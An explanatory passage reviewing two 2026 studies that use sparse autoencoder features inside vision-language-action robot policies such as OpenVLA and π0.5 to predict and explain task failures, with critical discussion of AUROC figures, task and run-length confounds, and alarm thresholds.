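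Robot policies offer a different test because their failures unfold over time and a camera records them. These policies are vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran one called OpenVLA 50 times on each of ten simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs. They then trained an SAE with 2,048 features on its hidden states.

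Of the 30 runs in which one feature, number 480, reached its highest levels, 29 failed, and these runs came from four different tasks. In the recordings, when the feature was highly active, the robot was standing almost still near the object it was supposed to move.

Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a feature, even in a search of 2,048 features, but differences between tasks could explain part of the result. The policy's success rate ranged from 12% on putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% on placing a book in a caddy. A feature that responded only to the moka-pot task would have about 26 failures among its top 30 runs, and three of the five strongest failure features were specific to that task. Rogers and colleagues do not report how feature 480 performs within each task. Failed runs also give a feature more time to reach a high peak, because they last until the time limit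 while successful runs end early.

The same problem affects their failure predictor, a linear classifier that takes all the features over the last 40 time steps as input. To test whether its warnings came in time, the researchers restored the simulator to earlier moments and reran the policy four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which these retries almost always failed. Before that point, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). The published success rates imply that scoring every run by its task's overall failure rate would give an AUROC of 0.70. The two figures cover different sets of runs, but they show that a predictor could do this well by recognising the task.

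An operator would also face a hard choice of threshold. Runs last at most 520 steps.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report much better detection in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They gave features names such as "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if the feature was active almost exclusively when the description was true. A classifier then used how long each named feature stayed on and how often it switched to detect failures. For OpenVLA, they tested the classifier on new starting positions and on a task left out of training. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on three groups of tasks, with false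 alarms in 3% to 5% of successful runs. For a second policy, π0.5, its AUROC was 0.991, with 3% false alarms. A monitor that used the full hidden states did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.988 and 6% false alarms.

These alarms mostly detect failures that have already begun. The median alarm came 10 to 28 steps after the point researchers marked as the start of the failure. This is still much faster than waiting for a run to last unusually long, which took 49 to 158 steps.

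Results were weaker when the monitor could not use differences between tasks or in run length to predict failure. For a third policy, LingBot-VLA, the researchers scored each task separately and used only the opening frames. The AUROC was 0.72 for pressing a bell and 0.58 for lifting a pot. Most of the pot failures happened after those frames, so the monitor had little opportunity to detect them. On a physical robot, again with each task scored separately, the same kind of monitor reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60, and both intervals included 0.5, the value expected by chance. The operator stopped failing runs after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

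The named features were meant to explain failures as well as detect them. If the feature for closing the gripper comes on but the one for being near the bowl does not, the policy may be closing the gripper too early. Clamping features at high values showed that many of them influence movement. In OpenVLA, clamping pushed the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements, but in π0.5, clamping the feature named for one direction pushed the arm the opposite way.

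A language model then turned the record of active features into a short diagnosis. It named the right category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a fixed rule applied to the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these results to their list of concepts, which omits some of the task phases that distinguish one kind of failure from another.
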